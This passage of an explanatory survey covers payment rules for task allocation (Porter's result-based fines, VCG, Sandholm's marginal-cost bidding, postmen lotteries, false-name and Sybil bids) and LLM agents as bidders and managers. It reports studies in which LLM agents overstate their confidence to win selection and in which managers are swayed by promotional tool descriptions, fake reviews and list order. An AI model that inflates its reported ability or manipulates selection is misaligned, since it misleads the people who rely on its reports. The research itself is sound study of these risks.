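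The second-price rule from the telephone auction does not apply directly to claims of ability. A carrier's cost affects only the carrier, so the manager can ask for it and pay the winner the runner-up's price. An agent's chance of success also affects what the manager gets. Suppose costs are zero and the manager pays the winner for the amount by which its declared reliability exceeds the runner-up's. The payment then rises with the winner's own claim, so every agent does best to claim it is certain to succeed. Paying a fixed sum only on success has the same result, because an agent with no costs loses nothing by trying.

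Porter and colleagues base the winner's payment on whether it actually succeeds instead of on its declared reliability. The manager awards the task to the agent with the highest declared surplus, which is the value of the task times the declared probability of success, minus the declared cost. If the winner succeeds, it receives the full value of the task minus the surplus its best rival would have produced. If it fails, it pays the rival's surplus as a fine.

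Suppose a task is worth 100 to the manager. Agent A has a cost of 20 and succeeds with probability 0.9, so its expected surplus is 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70. Agent B has a cost of 10 and succeeds with probability 0.5, so its expected surplus is 40. A wins if both are honest, but B can win by claiming a probability of 0.95, which raises its declared surplus to 85.

| | Winner | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Winner's expected profit |
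|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 100 − 40 = 60 | −40 | 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 − 20 = 30 |
| B claims 0.95 | B | 100 − 70 = 30 | −70 | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 70 − 10 = −30 |

B wins the job by lying, but it expects to lose 30 on it. If it had told the truth, it would not have won the job and would have paid nothing. If the manager instead paid a flat 60 on success and nothing on failure, the same lie would earn B an expected 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20.

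The rule works because the winner's claim does not enter into its own payment. If *V* is the value of the task, *p* the winner's true probability of success, *c* its true cost and *W* the best rival's declared surplus, the winner expects

*p*(*V* − *W*) − (1 − *p*)*W* − *c* = (*pV* − *c*) − *W*.

This is the winner's true surplus minus its rival's declared surplus, so it is positive only if the winner is truly the better choice, given what the rival declared. An agent's claim decides whether it wins, as in the telephone auction, but a winner gets no more money for a bigger claim. The mechanism is therefore truthful, and an honest agent never expects a loss.

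The rule also protects the manager. When A wins, the manager keeps 40 whether A succeeds (100 − 60) or fails (the fine). When B wins the job by lying, the manager keeps 70 in either case, and B bears the loss caused by its lie.

### Where the payment rule stops working

This works only if the manager can collect the fine. If B has no money, or can disappear after a failure, it receives 30 on success and pays nothing otherwise. Its expected profit from lying is then 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5, so exaggerating is profitable again. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the payments and fines can be very large, especially when one agent is far better than the rest. Even an honest A loses 60, including its costs, in the one case in ten where it fails, so a small provider might reasonably decline to bid. The manager also needs a reliable way to tell whether the contractor has completed the task.

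The rule extends to several tasks if they are independent. When the value of tasks depends on their combination, Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee truthfulness, the best allocation, no expected loss for honest agents and no loss for the manager all at once. Suppose a manager needs a translation and a layout, values them only together, and has one agent available for each. The job is worth nothing if either agent is missing, so each can claim credit for nearly its whole value, and the manager pays almost twice what the job is worth.

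The same impossibility holds when one task cannot start until another has succeeded. An agent's earnings then depend on whether the agents before it told the truth about their own reliability. For this case, Porter and colleagues guarantee only that honesty is an agent's best policy if the others are honest too. This matters for orchestrators because the subtasks they assign often depend on one another.

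*Trust-based mechanisms* address cases where a manager learns about an agent's reliability from others who have used it and who may be bidders themselves. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) shows that the original rule can fail to find the best allocation in such cases, and extends the rule to settings where the probability of success depends on several agents' private reports.

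The payment rule deters a self-interested contractor from taking the job and then not attempting it, since it would owe the fine and gain nothing. Porter and colleagues left malicious agents to future work. In the example, a saboteur that claimed certain success at no cost would win the job and then owe 70 for failing on purpose. Most protocols impose no such penalty for sabotage, but some opponents will accept it, and a fine does not recover leaked data.

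### Language models as bidders

An LLM has no money of its own, which raises the question of whether it would exaggerate to win work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* with six agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models. Each agent had found material that might answer a query, and a coordinator would use only two of the six. The researchers fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs.

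Agents stated confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they stood to gain from selection than when they received a neutral request. Of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating, 95.8% did so. The evidence was the same in both conditions, so the increase was a response to the payoff.

To penalise inaccuracy, Zhou and colleagues added a Brier score, which deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The average increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of agents still crossed the cutoff. Overstating by 0.1 adds only 0.01 times the penalty's weight to the expected penalty, while moving from just below the cutoff to just above it brings the whole benefit of selection. An agent close enough to the cutoff therefore gains by crossing it, however heavy the penalty.

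Their remedy takes back the benefit of being selected, pays for results that an audit confirms, charges each agent for the loss its selection causes the others, and adds the accuracy score. The audited payment and the charge together work much like Porter and colleagues' rule. Because the agents could not be expected to work out their best report unaided, the experimenters gave them a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. With this tool, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the accuracy score alone and 0.8% under the full scheme. A simpler version, without the audited payment or the charge, did nearly as well at 2.1% and more often made the same selection as honest reports would have.

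The scheme only works if the manager knows how much selection is worth to each agent. When Zhou and colleagues set that value 5% off, the full scheme reproduced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases, and the simpler one in about 15%. The guarantee does not cover a provider that values the work for a hidden reason, such as access to the client's data. The scheme also audits agents that were not selected, which requires their material to exist already. When a manager assigns a job that nobody has started, it can check only the winner.

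Bids can mislead a manager even when they are not exaggerated. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which a router assigns the review of a contract using bids and self-rated ability. Only one reviewer had access to the policy documents needed to find the contract's decisive flaw. Across ten models and 240 runs, the router passed over that reviewer in 149 runs (62.1%). The rate ranged from 16.7% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% with Mistral Large 3. All the runs used the same contract, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

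Ma and colleagues also had each model review the contract alone, to compare claimed with measured ability. The commercial reviewer overclaimed the most, but the generalist's claims were about right on average. A payment rule that removes the reward for lying would not help a manager that chooses an honest generalist when it needs an agent with the policy documents. Smith's eligibility specification is closer to what the manager needs, because it replaces self-assessed ability with a yes-or-no condition, such as access to a document, that a company can check for itself. Time pressure had the largest effect of anything tested, and removing it cut misrouting from 23 runs in 30 to 6.

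### How language models choose a contractor

When an LLM acts as manager, the wording of the descriptions it reads can affect its choice even if the claims contain no information. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on tools, whose names and descriptions resemble those on an Agent Card.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 requests, each with a tool that could handle it, and added a copy of the tool with an edited description. They tested each pair in both orders. When the edit called the tool the most effective one for its purpose, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 79.5% of cases and the original in 18.0%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Adding an instruction to call the tool whenever possible raised the ratio to more than 7 to 1, but the claim alone produced much of the effect. Saying that the tool was actively maintained gave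 a ratio of about 4 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and less than 2 to 1 with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so an edit that works on one manager may have little effect on another.

Tests with identical tools cannot show whether praise can lead a model to choose a worse one. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) examined this in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data came in. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools. Combining four kinds of empty praise raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification was no more effective than a single superlative.

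Praise never led either model to choose a tool that did not cover the required region or language. But when the praised tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, nano chose it in 51% of trials, compared with 16% without the praise. Nano did worst on a task involving a 300 MB file, where it chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials when the weaker tool was praised. The comparison between kinds of limit was not preregistered and rests on only a few applications, but it suggests that managers should state requirements as plain conditions wherever they can.

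Wang also compared ways to reduce the effect. Listing capabilities and limits in separate fields, without sales text, raised nano's rate of correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Warning models in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of one model in five. These results favour a fix by the registry over one by each manager, although a provider can still enter false numbers in those fields.

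Providers have little reason to voluntarily stop praising themselves. Wang describes this as a prisoner's dilemma: each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if all add it, their shares return to where they started and each has paid for the copywriting. A provider may also gain without praising itself or lying. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that among equivalent tools, the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the description resembled the request, so a provider can gain by wording its description the way it expects clients to phrase their requests.

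### Position and speed

Models also respond to the order in which tools are listed, which has nothing to do with the bidder. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, given two identical tools, used the first one listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Wang found a gap of about 72 percentage points in the same direction for both small OpenAI models, but in a separate exploratory test Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the tool listed second. A registry can cancel this bias on average by shuffling its list for each query.

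Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft studied a fuller version of the problem in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In their simulated market, assistant agents search for a restaurant or building contractor for customers, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. The larger version of this market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Position in the search results made little difference to the strongest models, but the order in which proposals arrived mattered a great deal. Depending on the model and market, assistants accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and the third in few or none. Bansal and colleagues report that the first proposal usually had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Accepting an early offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an assistant that does so habitually never learns whether they are. Providers then have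 more reason to reply fast than to improve their service, and a careless agent that answers at once can beat a careful one that first checks whether it can do the job.

The contract net's deadline for bids was a simple safeguard against favoring fast bidders, though Smith did not present it as one. If a manager waits for the deadline and then shuffles the bids before an LLM reads them, agents gain nothing by bidding early, though this adds some delay.

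Inviting more bidders did not help either. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, and competing bids can expose a false claim only if the manager compares them.

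Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all manipulation through fake awards and invented customer reviews, whereas smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent more payments to businesses that used these tactics. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but Wang's 2026 results are a reminder that many managers will run on small, cheap models.

### What LLM protocols do about false claims

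A2A omits the classical defence. It does not distinguish a provider's claims from measured performance, and it leaves payment, which Porter and colleagues' rule relies on, to a separate Google protocol called AP2. How much this matters depends on how a client chooses contractors. The A2A sample system used for *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) had the contractor's address fixed in its code, so the experimenters had to add a step in which a model chose among cards before they could test the effect of longer names and repeated descriptions. A client with a fixed list of contractors is safe from promotional claims but gets little from open discovery.

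Screening cards with another model is a partial substitute. *We Have All the Cards* tested nine LLM judges on artificial cards with ten kinds of manipulation, including false claims of ability, and the judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the security problems. A judge that sees only the card can detect suspicious wording, but it can't distinguish a modest, well-written false claim from a true one.

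Researchers have meanwhile reinvented much of the defence against exaggerated claims. Prakash's labels for the origin of a score draw on older work on trust and reputation, but agents still have an incentive to exaggerate wherever a manager uses self-claimed scores. Zhou and colleagues change that incentive, citing the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves and a 2011 paper by Boutilier on paying experts for forecasts. They do not cite Porter and colleagues, who also built on the three economists' work and had already tied a contractor's pay to whether it finishes the job.

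## Lying about costs and tasks

A contractor that is able to do a job can still lie about what it will cost. Smith's contract net gave contractors no reason to do this, because managers chose them by suitability and didn't pay them. Sandholm (1993) added prices in a system called TRACONET, which let dispatch centres at different companies pay one another to take over truck deliveries. He tested it with five centres around Finland, three belonging to one company and two to another.

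### Bidding at marginal cost

Suppose *f*(*T*) is the cost of the best set of routes for a set of deliveries *T*. A centre that already has the deliveries *T*₀ works out what an announced set *T* would add:

*c*(*T*) = *f*(*T*₀ ∪ *T*) − *f*(*T*₀).

A centre's marginal cost is its cost with the new task minus its cost without it. A truck that already passes the address can deliver one more parcel for almost nothing, while a centre with no truck nearby has to send one. The manager calculates what it would save by giving the deliveries away and announces that figure as its maximum price. A centre bids its marginal cost if this is below the maximum. When everyone reports accurately, each contract moves work to a centre that can do it more cheaply.

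In Sandholm's experiment, the price was halfway between the manager's maximum and the bid. Suppose the manager would save 100 and the contractor's marginal cost is 60. If both are honest, the price is 80 and each gains 20. But the contractor can read the maximum in the announcement. If it has no rivals, it can bid 98, receive 99 and gain 39. The manager can defend itself by announcing a lower maximum, but if that is below 60, it gets no bid and both sides lose a trade worth 40. Sandholm remarks that paying the contractor its own bid would be closer to real competition. That rule would give the contractor even more reason to exaggerate, since an honest bid would only cover its costs.

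Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, suggests having agents bid their marginal cost, because competition will eventually push prices down to it. This is plausible when many similar contractors want the same work, but less so when one centre has the only truck in the area. That centre's marginal cost is then far below everyone else's, so it has the most room to exaggerate it.

A manager can't conclude that a contractor lied just because it reported the wrong cost, since an honest contractor may make the same error. Sandholm's delivery centres estimated their costs because finding the best routes takes exponential time. A centre could also have several bids pending, and the cost of one delivery depended on which of the others it won. The centres ignored their pending bids when setting a price, and sometimes had to accept work at a loss.

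### Second prices

In the telephone auction, with bids of 18, 20 and 23 cents, the second-price rule removes MCI's reason to bid above its true minimum of 18. Bidding below 18 does not help either, because it changes MCI's result only when the lowest rival bid is between MCI's bid and 18, and MCI then wins the call at a loss. In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's example, MCI bids 1 cent, a rival bids 10, and MCI must carry the call for 10 cents.

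They also point to an expense that the lowest-bid rule creates outside any single auction. Carriers would pay programmers to model their rivals and find out which of the rivals' switching stations were down, and this work would not make calls cheaper. The second-price rule makes such research pointless, but the customer pays 20 cents for a call that MCI would have carried for 18. This premium shrinks as more carriers compete.

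### The VCG rule for several tasks

Separate auctions work badly when the cost of one task depends on another. Suppose a manager has two deliveries, X and Y, and three carriers with these costs:

| Carrier | X only | Y only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 11 | 7 | 18 |

The cheapest plan gives both deliveries to A for 10. If the manager auctions them separately and everyone bids the cost of a single delivery, B wins X and C wins Y, at a total cost of 13. Carrier A could bid as little as 1 for X if it were sure of winning Y, since the second delivery adds only 1 to its cost. Because it can't be sure, it has to guess what the others will do, and it no longer has a simple best bid under the second-price rule.

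The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule avoids the guessing by asking each carrier for its cost for every combination. The manager chooses the allocation with the lowest total reported cost, *C*. It then pays each winner *i*

*p*ᵢ = *C*₋ᵢ − (*C* − *c*ᵢ),

where *c*ᵢ is the winner's reported cost for the tasks it receives and *C*₋ᵢ is the lowest total cost if that agent had not taken part. The payment is what the winner's presence saves the others. Without A, the deliveries would cost 13, so A receives 13 − (10 − 10) = 13 and makes a profit of 3. In the telephone auction the same formula gives MCI 20 − (18 − 18) = 20 cents, the second-lowest bid.

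The winner cannot increase its profit by lying. Its profit is its payment minus its true cost, which equals *C*₋ᵢ minus the sum of its own true cost and the others' reported costs. The winner cannot influence *C*₋ᵢ, so its profit is highest when that sum is smallest. If it reports its true cost, the manager minimises this sum.

### The postmen

Agents may also trade tasks directly, without money. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) describes two postmen who start from the same post office with separate bags of letters and must return there after delivering them. Their only effort is walking, which they can reduce by swapping letters. Neither can see into the other's bag, and they begin by telling each other where their letters go.

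In one example, the mailboxes stand along a circular road 8 units long. The first postman has a letter for a box 1 unit from the post office and another for a box 3 units away in the opposite direction. The second has one letter, for the box on the far side of the circle. Delivering only his own letters, each would walk 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, so each expects to walk 4 units.

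Now the first postman hides the letter for the nearest box. He appears to need only 6 units, to the other box and back, so he can't be expected to accept a deal in which he walks all 8. The second postman has to walk 8 units anyway, so he loses nothing by taking one more letter, compared with working alone, and he agrees. The first postman then secretly delivers the hidden letter, walking 2 units, and the second has no way to find out. The lie cuts the first postman's expected walk from 4 units to 2, doubles the second's from 4 to 8 and raises the total from 8 to 10.

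Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is a lottery in which one postman delivers all the announced letters with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. They set *p* so that both expect to save the same distance compared with what they claimed they would walk alone. With the letter hidden, this means 6 − 8*p* = 8 − 8(1 − *p*), so *p* = 3/8. The liar walks the whole circle with probability 3/8, passing the hidden letter's box on the way, and otherwise walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. He expects to walk 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, slightly more than the 4 he would expect to walk if he told the truth.

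### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

The postmen can lie about their tasks in three ways:

- A hidden task is a real one that the agent does not mention, like the letter for the nearest box.
- A phantom task is an invented one that the agent could not hand over. A postman might claim a letter for a remote box beyond one of his real addresses. The other won't go that far, so the liar gets the route on that side and turns back early. In the 1989 paper's example, this raises the liar's saving from 3 units to 4.
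- A decoy task is also invented, but the agent can produce it on demand. A postman asked for the missing letter scribbles a note to "Dear Resident" and hands it over.

A lottery can expose a phantom letter, because the other postman may have to deliver everything and will ask for the letter that does not exist. A large enough penalty deters this lie. It does not deter decoys, which are made-up letters that the liar can produce when asked, and software agents can make up plausible work with very little effort.

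Whether an agent can gain by lying depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguish three nested classes. In a subadditive domain, such as the postmen's walks, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. A concave domain also requires that extra tasks never add more cost to a set than to a smaller set within it, as when two agents query a database and can share parts of their queries. In a modular domain, the cost of two sets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. Sending faxes is modular if the only cost is connecting to each destination.

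| Domain | Lies that can pay when agents divide the tasks outright | Lies that can pay when a lottery gives one agent everything |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive (postmen) | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Decoy; phantom if the penalty is too small |
| Concave (database) | Hidden, phantom, decoy | None |
| Modular (faxes) | Hidden | None |

The lottery has to be all-or-nothing to leave agents no safe way to profit from a lie. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that lotteries over other divisions of the work would do the same, but by 1993 they had found that an agent could profit from hiding a task under such lotteries, even in modular domains.

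The hidden-letter trick also requires the liar to know where the other postman has to go, so it may be rare in practice. Decoys are more worrying because they require less knowledge. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) finds that in subadditive domains a decoy often benefits the liar even when the liar does not fully know the other agent's tasks. A designer therefore needs to know how costs combine before choosing a rule. Two LLM agents that would each pay to process the same long documents resemble the fax senders and could safely use the lottery. Agents whose savings depend on the order of the work may be closer to the postmen.

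### What truthful payments cost

The VCG rule requires a lot of information and computation. With 20 tasks, each agent must price more than a million combinations. The manager must then find the cheapest allocation, and find it again with each winner left out in turn. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, warn that settling for a fairly good allocation to save computation usually destroys truthfulness. An agent's profit under the rule rises as the total cost falls, so if the manager's method misses the cheapest allocation, an agent may be able to earn more by misreporting its costs in a way that leads the manager to that allocation.

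Overpayment can be far larger than the telephone customer's 2 cents. Nisan and Ronen apply the VCG rule to a network in which a message must cross several links, each owned by a different agent. The same formula covers a job that passes through several contractors. Suppose five agents each do one step at a cost of 1, and the only alternative is a single agent that does the whole job for 15. If any one of the five were missing, the job would cost 15. The other four cost 4, so each agent receives 15 − 4 = 11. The manager pays 55 for work that costs 5, because each payment includes the full 10 saved by using the chain. Orchestrators often split jobs into chains like this, and the more links a chain has, the more times the manager pays for the same saving.

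The rule also minimises only the total cost, but a manager may instead want the last task to finish as early as possible, a case Nisan and Ronen examined. Their MinWork mechanism gives each task to the agent that reports the shortest time for it and pays that agent the second-shortest reported time. This is truthful, but it can overload one agent. If there are ten agents and ten tasks, and one agent takes 59 minutes per task while the others take 60, the faster agent gets all ten and finishes after 590 minutes, whereas giving each agent one task would take an hour.

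With *n* agents, MinWork's schedule can take up to *n* times as long as the best one. Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a time below twice the best, and conjectured that none can guarantee better than *n* times the best. Computer scientists proved the conjecture two decades later. The limit comes from truthfulness alone, so a faster computer would not remove it.

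Nisan and Ronen found ways around this limit by changing the conditions. For two agents, a randomized mechanism keeps the expected finishing time to at most 7/4 times the best possible. If the manager pays only after observing how long each task took, a truthful mechanism can reach the best schedule, though computing it may take exponential time. Porter and colleagues' payment for results also relies on the manager learning more once the work is done.

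None of these mechanisms restrains an agent that wants to do harm, since the proofs cover only rational, selfish agents. A malicious carrier can win calls in order to drop them, and it can also do damage without winning. If AT&T wanted to hurt MCI and knew its costs, it could bid just above 18 cents. MCI would still win but would make almost no profit, and AT&T would lose nothing. The proofs also assume that each bidder is a single party acting alone and that the manager applies the rule as announced.

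### Language models as honest bidders

Under a truthful mechanism, honesty is a bidder's best strategy, but bidders may not follow it. Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether language models bid honestly. They ran sealed-bid auctions in which three agents competed to buy one item and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. This is the telephone auction in reverse, and an agent again does best to bid its true value. In the standard example, the agents value the item at 40, 65 and 90. Each of two models from Meta's Llama family took part in 30 trials.

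| | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Item went to the agent that valued it most | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Winner bid its exact value | 30 of 30 (100%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Range of winning bids (true value 90) | 90 | 75 to 100 |

In the second row, the smaller model's winning bids look more like imprecision than strategy, since they averaged only 0.93 below the true value and some were above it. The perfect allocation in the first row is partly due to the wide gap between the two highest values. A bid of 75 still beats a rival bid of 65, but it would lose to a rival bid of 80, and the item would go to the wrong agent.

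The study also tested only two older models from one family, in one kind of auction. In a first run, Scout appeared less truthful because the experimenters' software took the first number in its answer as the bid, even when that number was part of the model's reasoning. Albayaydh and Zhao also tested a setting closer to task allocation, in which three agents with private costs had to agree on who would do which of five tasks. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded, but success required all three agents to settle on an identical division within six rounds, so the result is evidence about coordination more than honesty.

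Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a theorem's guarantee does not automatically carry over to a model's behaviour. They add that a company could replace the model behind its agent and change how it bids without anyone noticing, since both models produced the same allocations. Zhou and colleagues also allowed for a difference between guarantee and behaviour by giving their agents a tool for finding the best report.

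The theorem is still useful because it applies mainly to the provider, the company that writes the model's instructions. The provider gains from a higher price, although the model does not. A lowest-bid rule therefore gives the provider a reason to tell its agent to inflate costs and to spend money on doing this well, and a truthful rule removes that reason. Under a truthful rule, the provider also does not need a language model to bid, because the best bid is the cost, and a few lines of ordinary code can submit it. Using such code would have prevented the smaller model's errors.

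Estimating costs accurately remains hard, and a payment rule that encourages truthful bids does not improve the estimates. A language model may need one attempt at a task or twenty, and its provider pays for each. Sandholm's dispatch centres had the same difficulty estimating the cost of their routes.

### COALESCE

*COALESCE* revives cost-based contracting for LLM agents. Before delegating a subtask, a client estimates what it would cost to do the work itself, including computation, memory, energy, hardware wear and the value of other jobs it would have to postpone. It compares this with the contractor's price plus the costs of delay, risk, sending data, and checking and integrating the result. The comparison resembles Sandholm's test of whether a manager saves more than it pays, but includes more kinds of cost. The client also weighs reliability, speed and security when it ranks contractors.

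A COALESCE client, however, chooses a contractor from advertised information before contacting it over A2A, so contractors don't compete by bidding for the particular task. The chosen contractor receives the price it quoted. The paper explains the VCG rule and its truthfulness but doesn't use it, so contractors have the same reason to overstate their costs as the carriers in a lowest-bid auction.

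Contractors in the simulations could not lie about their costs, because a formula sets each contractor's price from a base price, supply and demand, and the complexity of the task. The paper acknowledges that its model assumes contractors are perfectly reliable and report their abilities honestly. It lists collusion and price manipulation as risks it does not model, and leaves auctions and other incentives to future research.

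COALESCE's use of random selection would particularly reward a dishonest price. In 10% of decisions, the client picks a contractor at random to learn about the market, without first comparing prices. With 30 contractors, each can expect one such job in every 300 tasks however much it charges, so a contractor could quote an absurd price and wait to be picked. A client can set a maximum budget for a task, which would limit the overcharge, but the random choice itself includes no price check.

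The reported savings are weak evidence of how such a market would perform. *COALESCE* reports an average cost reduction of 41.8% in simulation and 20.3% over 240 tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 1.9% in a smaller run without the random choices. However, it lists the cost of doing a task locally as $0.00002 and the contractors' prices as $0.80 to $2.00, at least 40,000 times as much. It also reports savings of up to 344.4% on single tasks, though an ordinary cost reduction can exceed 100% only if the contractor pays the client.

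### What LLM protocols do about false costs

A2A omits the classical defence. Its messages can carry a price, but it defines no bids, auctions or payment rule. A client that pays whatever a contractor quotes therefore gives contractors, at best, the same incentives as a lowest-bid auction.

Albayaydh and Zhao cite the earlier work of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves and of Nisan and Ronen. They have written a format for running a VCG-style auction through A2A messages, which they hope to contribute as an extension. A bidder first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its bid and reveals the bid later, and software between the agents checks that the two match. This stops the bidder from changing its bid, but it can't show whether the bid was honest, which still depends on the payment rule. *COALESCE* also cites the VCG rule but leaves incentives to future work. Neither proposal deals with agents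 that hide tasks or invent them.

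## Many identities and colluding bidders

The proof that the VCG rule is truthful analyzes one bidder at a time, with everyone else's bids held fixed. The proof doesn't apply if one party controls several bids or if bidders agree beforehand what to bid. Both are easy on an open network, where a new identity may cost nothing.

### Bidding under two names

False-name bids are bids that one party makes under several identities. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) showed that such bids can be profitable under the VCG rule.

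Suppose a manager needs tasks A and B and pays by the VCG rule. Contractor X offers to do both for 10 and won't do one alone. Contractor Y's true cost is 6 per task, or 12 for both. If Y bids honestly, it loses and X receives 12. But Y can also register under two names, one offering A for 3 and the other offering B for 3. Their bids total 6, so they win. Without the first name, the manager would have to pay X's price of 10. The rule subtracts the second name's bid of 3 from that price and pays the first name 7. The second name also receives 7.

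| Y's bid | Who does the work | Manager pays | True cost of the work | Y's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for both, one name | X | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 for both, one name | Y | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 for each task, two names | Y | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 0 for each task, two names | Y | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Underbidding under one name loses money, as the theorem implies. With two names, each receives 10 minus the other's bid, so Y can raise its pay by bidding less. The manager pays each name for the whole saving, as it does each contractor in a chain.

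Splitting a bid can also lose the bidder money. If a third contractor offers B alone for 4, the name Y uses to bid on B receives only 4. Y then earns 11 for work that costs it 12. A bidder therefore needs some idea of its rivals' bids to know whether splitting will be profitable. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) includes a similar harmful split, and cites a result that the VCG rule still produces reasonably good allocations in some settings when bidders use false names.

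### What protection costs

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction can both prevent bidders from profiting by using false names and always choose the best allocation. Their proof concerns auctions that sell goods, but the argument also applies to the two tasks.

Suppose one real specialist can do A for 3 and another can do B for 3. The cheapest allocation gives them the work. Each would still win with any bid below 7, so a truthful mechanism has to pay each about 7 to keep them from gaining by overstating their costs. Now suppose a single contractor can do each task for 3. The manager must pay the contractor about 14 for both tasks, or the contractor would pose as the two specialists. Y, whose true cost is 12, can then claim the same costs as that contractor and collect 14 under a single name. The manager therefore has to accept lies, false names or a worse allocation.

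Yokoo and colleagues show that false names are unprofitable under the VCG rule if each additional group of bidders adds less value the more bidders there already are. The example violates this condition. Y's first name adds nothing by itself, because X still has to do both tasks, but the second name then adds a lot. If X had also offered each task separately for 5, Y's two names would have received 5 each and Y would have lost 2. However, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that, for goods, people often use combined bids because some items are worth more together.

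The simplest protected auction is the Set mechanism, which sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. In task allocation, the manager would award the whole job to one contractor. This excludes Y's two names, since neither offers the whole job, but it also excludes two real specialists. The work then costs 10 when specialists could have done it for 6.

The Minimal Bundle mechanism wastes less because it gives the highest bidder only the goods that bidder needs, then offers the rest to the next bidder whose bundle doesn't overlap. A winner pays the highest rival bid for a bundle that overlaps its own. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, a bidder pays $70 for A and B together, because the highest overlapping bid is $70. If the bidder bought them under separate names, it would pay $50 for A and $70 for B.

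These mechanisms are truthful and resist false names, but they can lose much of the possible value. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) cites a proof that, under a minor condition, no such auction for *m* goods can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value, which is a fifth for nine goods. If the auction must also withstand bidders that win under a false name and then disappear, the guarantee falls to 1/*m*, which the Set mechanism achieves. These are worst cases, and an auction may usually do much better. In simulations in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000), a false-name-resistant auction called LDS did better than selling everything in one bundle.

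Bidders that win a task and then disappear are a particular problem in task allocation. Suppose Y wants only task B, which costs it 8. It bids 8 for B under its own name and offers to do A for nothing under a throwaway name. Y receives 10 for B under the VCG rule, so it gains 2. The throwaway bidder then disappears, and nobody does A.

### Douceur's argument

A manager could avoid these losses if it knew which names belonged to the same party. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large network unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence in a system.

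A manager that has never met the agents on a network sees only their messages. It can tell that two names belong to different parties only by setting a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time. Douceur shows that an attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest agent the manager wants to admit can still pass this test as 1,000 agents. If the manager tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and create as many names as it likes.

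Asking known agents to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If three vouchers are enough, three colluding parties can vouch for any number of invented agents. Honest vouchers can also be fooled unless they all run their tests at the same time. With 300 honest agents testing at different times and three vouchers required, even the weakest attacker can obtain 100 identities by approaching the agents in groups of three.

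Tests therefore work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every name simultaneously, and the number of agents required to vouch for a name exceeds the number of bad agents. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in 2002. They are no more realistic for LLM agents, since some run on laptops and others in data centres.

Douceur also warns about systems that rely implicitly on an identity authority. One storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so a proposed privacy feature that let machines change addresses would have weakened its security. A2A similarly relies on the domain name system, but one company can register many domains and publish a correctly signed card on each.

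*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification can eliminate Sybil attacks only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no way to ensure this. Singh and Sycara's certificates for agents would not have helped, because one agent could hold several.

### Charging for names and checking them

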